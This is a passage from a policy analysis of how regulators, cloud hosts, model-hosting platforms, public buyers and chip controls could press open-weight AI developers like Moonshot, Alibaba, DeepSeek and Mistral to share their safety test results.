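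| Inference hosts and clouds | The hosts and their governments | The hosts and their customers | Growing, as developers begin to charge hosts |
| Hosting platforms | Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying; Alibaba for ModelScope | People who share or download models there | Weak, because the files can move elsewhere |
| Public buyers and large customers | The buyers | Their own staff, who may lose a cheap model | Strong only if they pay the developer |
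| The developer's next model | The developer, its chip suppliers and governments | Users waiting for the model | Strongest, but only until release |

### The developer's own service

When a regulator blocks the developer's service, as Italy did with DeepSeek's chatbot, customers can often buy the same open-weight model from another company. On the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, seven hosts were already selling the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different hosts. Willison (2026) noted that most of them charged $3 per million input tokens, the same as Moonshot. A government could block Moonshot's own service without depriving many people of the model, which makes a threat to do so more believable.

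The threat might not worry Moonshot much. The company had so little computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups after K3's launch, according to the blog Interconnected. Moonshot would have lost little if one country had blocked it, because people elsewhere were waiting for the capacity.

### Inference hosts and clouds

The largest open-weight models need so much hardware that most users will probably reach them through a host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files total 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 20 of them. Webster says the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run K3 themselves, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reaches the same view of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion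 parameters.

These judgements concern cost and don't measure how many people use hosts. The limit also doesn't apply to smaller models. Alibaba says Qwen3.8-27B can run on a laptop once compressed (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*), and Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. Tse and colleagues add that, for frontier open-weight models, the main misuse risk comes from well-resourced actors, who can afford their own hardware. Control over hosts would therefore restrict ordinary fraudsters more than hostile governments.

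Some developers now use their licences to regain some influence over the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires a company that sells the model as a service to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. That total includes revenue unrelated to K3, so Interconnected expects almost every cloud company that resells models to exceed it. The rule covers companies that give customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. It doesn't cover products that contain K3 as one feature, services that only relay requests to other hosts, or internal use. For example, a bank that runs K3 for its own staff needs no agreement and doesn't have to tell Moonshot anything.

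In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from their K3 services, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026). To calculate the share, a host would have to tell Moonshot how much K3 usage it had sold. A panel could then ask Moonshot for these totals, which developers don't normally get from other companies' servers. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a similar condition for large hosts, with a threshold of $50 million, and Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires some large hosts to pass a security review.

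These contracts also give the governments that regulate the hosts leverage over the developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that American courts would let the government ban the use of downloaded weights, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected argues that revenue-sharing contracts are easier to regulate. The US Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it considers them a security risk, and a sanctions listing would forbid the contract.

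Washington has therefore gained leverage over Moonshot, but a panel might not benefit. The United States opposed the UN panel's appointment, and its officials have been debating how to discourage the use of Chinese models. A ban would end both the contract and the usage reports. The threat of a ban would produce evidence only if officials offered to exempt developers that shared their test results, and such an exemption is not among the policies under debate.

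The cloud companies could themselves require evidence before selling a model. Moonshot needs them because big clouds are still the main way to reach business customers, according to Outlook Business. But Google makes competing models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so Moonshot would be giving its records to rivals or their investors. An independent tester could instead read the records and give the cloud company only a verdict.

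Legal liability would give hosts a stronger reason to ask developers for their test results. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that companies that distribute open-weight models commercially should bear a proportionate share of liability for foreseeable harm. A host that might have to pay for an attack would want to know, before selling the model, what the developer's tests had found. It might also raise prices to cover part of the cost, or stop offering models from developers that refused to answer.

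### Hosting platforms

In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. ModelScope would be an awkward place to collect evidence about DeepSeek because the site is run by Alibaba, a DeepSeek competitor.

A platform can attach conditions to a download. Users of Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, must agree to an acceptable-use policy on Hugging Face before downloading it, and the site records their agreement, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). As a condition of listing a large model, a platform could also ask the developer which risk tests it had run and which results it was keeping private.

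Conditions on use tend to disappear when people alter a model and upload it again. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2025. It traces 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, compression and similar changes. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about an eighth would still show one after four steps.

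The researchers also checked how often outsiders could tell from public information which restrictions applied to a model. One step from the original model, they could for 38% of models. The share was above half at some of the next three steps, but it fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Much of the information was missing, and some of the rest was ambiguous. Software packages on PyPI, a large library of Python code, did not show the same sharp drop. Packages there list the other packages they depend on in machine-readable form, while someone who uploads an altered model has to restate its restrictions.

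Xu, Ye and colleagues measured labels on one platform, and whether a label repeats a restriction doesn't show whether the user obeys it. Restrictions seem to be lost even more often when people build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

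A platform could reduce these losses. Xu, Ye and colleagues found that making altered models inherit the original's licence would help only with nearly complete enforcement, partly because some families of models have no licence statement to inherit. They found that requiring every uploader to declare a licence would help even with moderate enforcement. To keep test evidence attached to models, a platform would probably also do better to require a form than to ask uploaders to pass documents on.

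Hugging Face's owners have little commercial reason to add such a form. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed a letter with more than 20 other companies urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models, so it profits when more people use them. In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models from every developer. He has since resigned, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. His successor could interpret the promise differently.

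The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Competition officials usually want a distribution point to stay open to all suppliers, so any conditions they set are more likely to require equal access than safety evidence.

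Even a determined platform would have limited power over a well-known developer. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link, and it could do so again. A little-known company depends more on the platforms for an audience. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted few users, so the company published the weights of later ones, and its reputation grew with them. Refusing to list a little-known company's new model would hurt it far more than removing an old one that people had already copied.

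### Public buyers and large customers

A government that buys access to a closed model can require the developer to share evidence as a term of the contract, but with an open-weight model there may be no contract. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks cut off from the internet, without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating over its usage policy. This makes the government less dependent on the developer, but it also means the government can't make a purchase conditional on receiving evidence.

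A government can still refuse to use models whose developers document them badly. The German benchmark MÖVE gives officials one way to compare documentation. OpenAI said that gpt-oss would help extend "democratic AI rails", so it evidently wants governments to adopt the models even if they pay nothing. But refusing may be expensive. Qwen3.8-Max costs about $6 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. The two differ in ability, but an agency with a limited budget might choose the cheaper one without asking many questions.

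Buyers have more influence when they pay the developer for hosting, customisation or support. Even then, the developer would usually give them evidence in confidence. Governments that support the panels could add a clause to their standard contracts allowing developers' test results to go to a panel as well. This would cost the buyer little, though a developer might charge more or refuse to sign.

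### Pressure before the next release

Pressure works best before a release, when the developer still has all the benefits to gain. Suppose a release is worth 100 to a developer, with 60 of that coming in the first weeks from publicity, new users and investor interest. The developer would lose 30 by sharing its test results. If it refuses, there is an even chance that a government carries out a threat to block the model. Before the release, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than 30, so the developer shares. A month later only 40 is left to lose, so the expected loss from refusing falls to 0.5 × 40 = 20, and the developer keeps its results to itself.

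Evidence is also more useful while the weights are still private. Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate steps for models of moderate risk, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users only. Moonshot waited eleven days before publishing K3's weights, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. Those delays gave outsiders a chance to seek evidence before the weights were public. To use such a chance, a panel would need to know whom to ask and have experts free to read the results within days, which doesn't fit well with an annual report cycle.

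Few governments have a procedure for applying pressure once weights are public. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the US regard limits on releasing weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose them. According to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, Meta could gain nothing from that review by sharing its evidence on Muse Spark Open. The EU's Code of Practice does include a procedure for applying pressure after release, but only for models with systemic risk.

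The Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials may be relying on American developers, whose models are roughly six months ahead, to run into new dangers first. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a pathogen could change their minds. Beijing might then require more tests before a release, but it would decide whether foreigners saw the results.

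Early pressure may also push a developer to release the weights without notice or to keep them private. If the weights stay private, outsiders can't test them, but the developer has to run the model as a service, which governments can block. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, probably for commercial reasons, so foreign regulators have more leverage over that model than over Qwen3.8-Max. They could use that leverage to ask about the older model too.

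Developers also need chips to train the next model. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent them abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American rivals are also acting against methods Chinese developers have long relied on. This is probably the strongest pressure on any open-weight developer today, but Washington designed the rule to enforce its export controls, and a Chinese company can't expect more chips in return for sharing safety records.

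*The Open-Weight Paradox* still treats hardware as the best place for control, because people can copy weights instantly, as they can encryption software, while inspectors can find and count physical equipment such as centrifuges. It proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone restricts the use of chips, logging each decision publicly, and setting an expiry date for the powers to restrict them. Countries that ran this scheme together could offer access to chips in exchange for evidence, although China would have to trust a system that depends largely on American technology.

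### What each developer could lose

Alibaba and Mistral are the developers that depend most on selling services around their models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that programmers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products, according to AI Central. A foreign government that restricted Alibaba's cloud could therefore cost the company more than it earns from any one model. But the restriction would also hurt local companies that store data on that cloud, and Alibaba probably earns most of its cloud income in China, where foreign regulators have no power.

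Mistral is much smaller and sells directly to firms and governments. In 2025 CMA CGM, a French shipping company, committed €100 million to a five-year partnership, and France's armed forces ministry has since signed a framework agreement with Mistral. Customers like these could make sharing evidence a condition of renewing their contracts, and Mistral would find it hard to refuse. But the French state is unlikely to threaten this, because Mistral is France's leading AI company and the state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a share of it. In the inequality, L is high but p is low.

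DeepSeek seems to have the least income to lose. In March 2025 it calculated that its models would bring in about $562,000 a day, or $205 million a year, if every user paid R1's full price. It added that its actual revenue was much lower, partly because its app and website were free. That calculation is older than V4 and may be out of date. Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether Chinese developers can build lasting businesses on open weights. DeepSeek's founder also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for the company's early research, so DeepSeek did not need customers to train its first models. Threats to its sales abroad would probably achieve little. Chips matter more to it, and so may its scientific reputation, which persuaded it to answer *Nature*'s reviewers.

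Meta also has little revenue to lose from a boycott of Muse Spark Open, because about 98% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 came from advertising. The EU can still press Meta, because the AI Act would allow a fine of up to about $4.9 billion, based on Meta's 2024 revenue. DeepSeek's maximum fine would probably be only €15 million, and the Commission might struggle to collect it.
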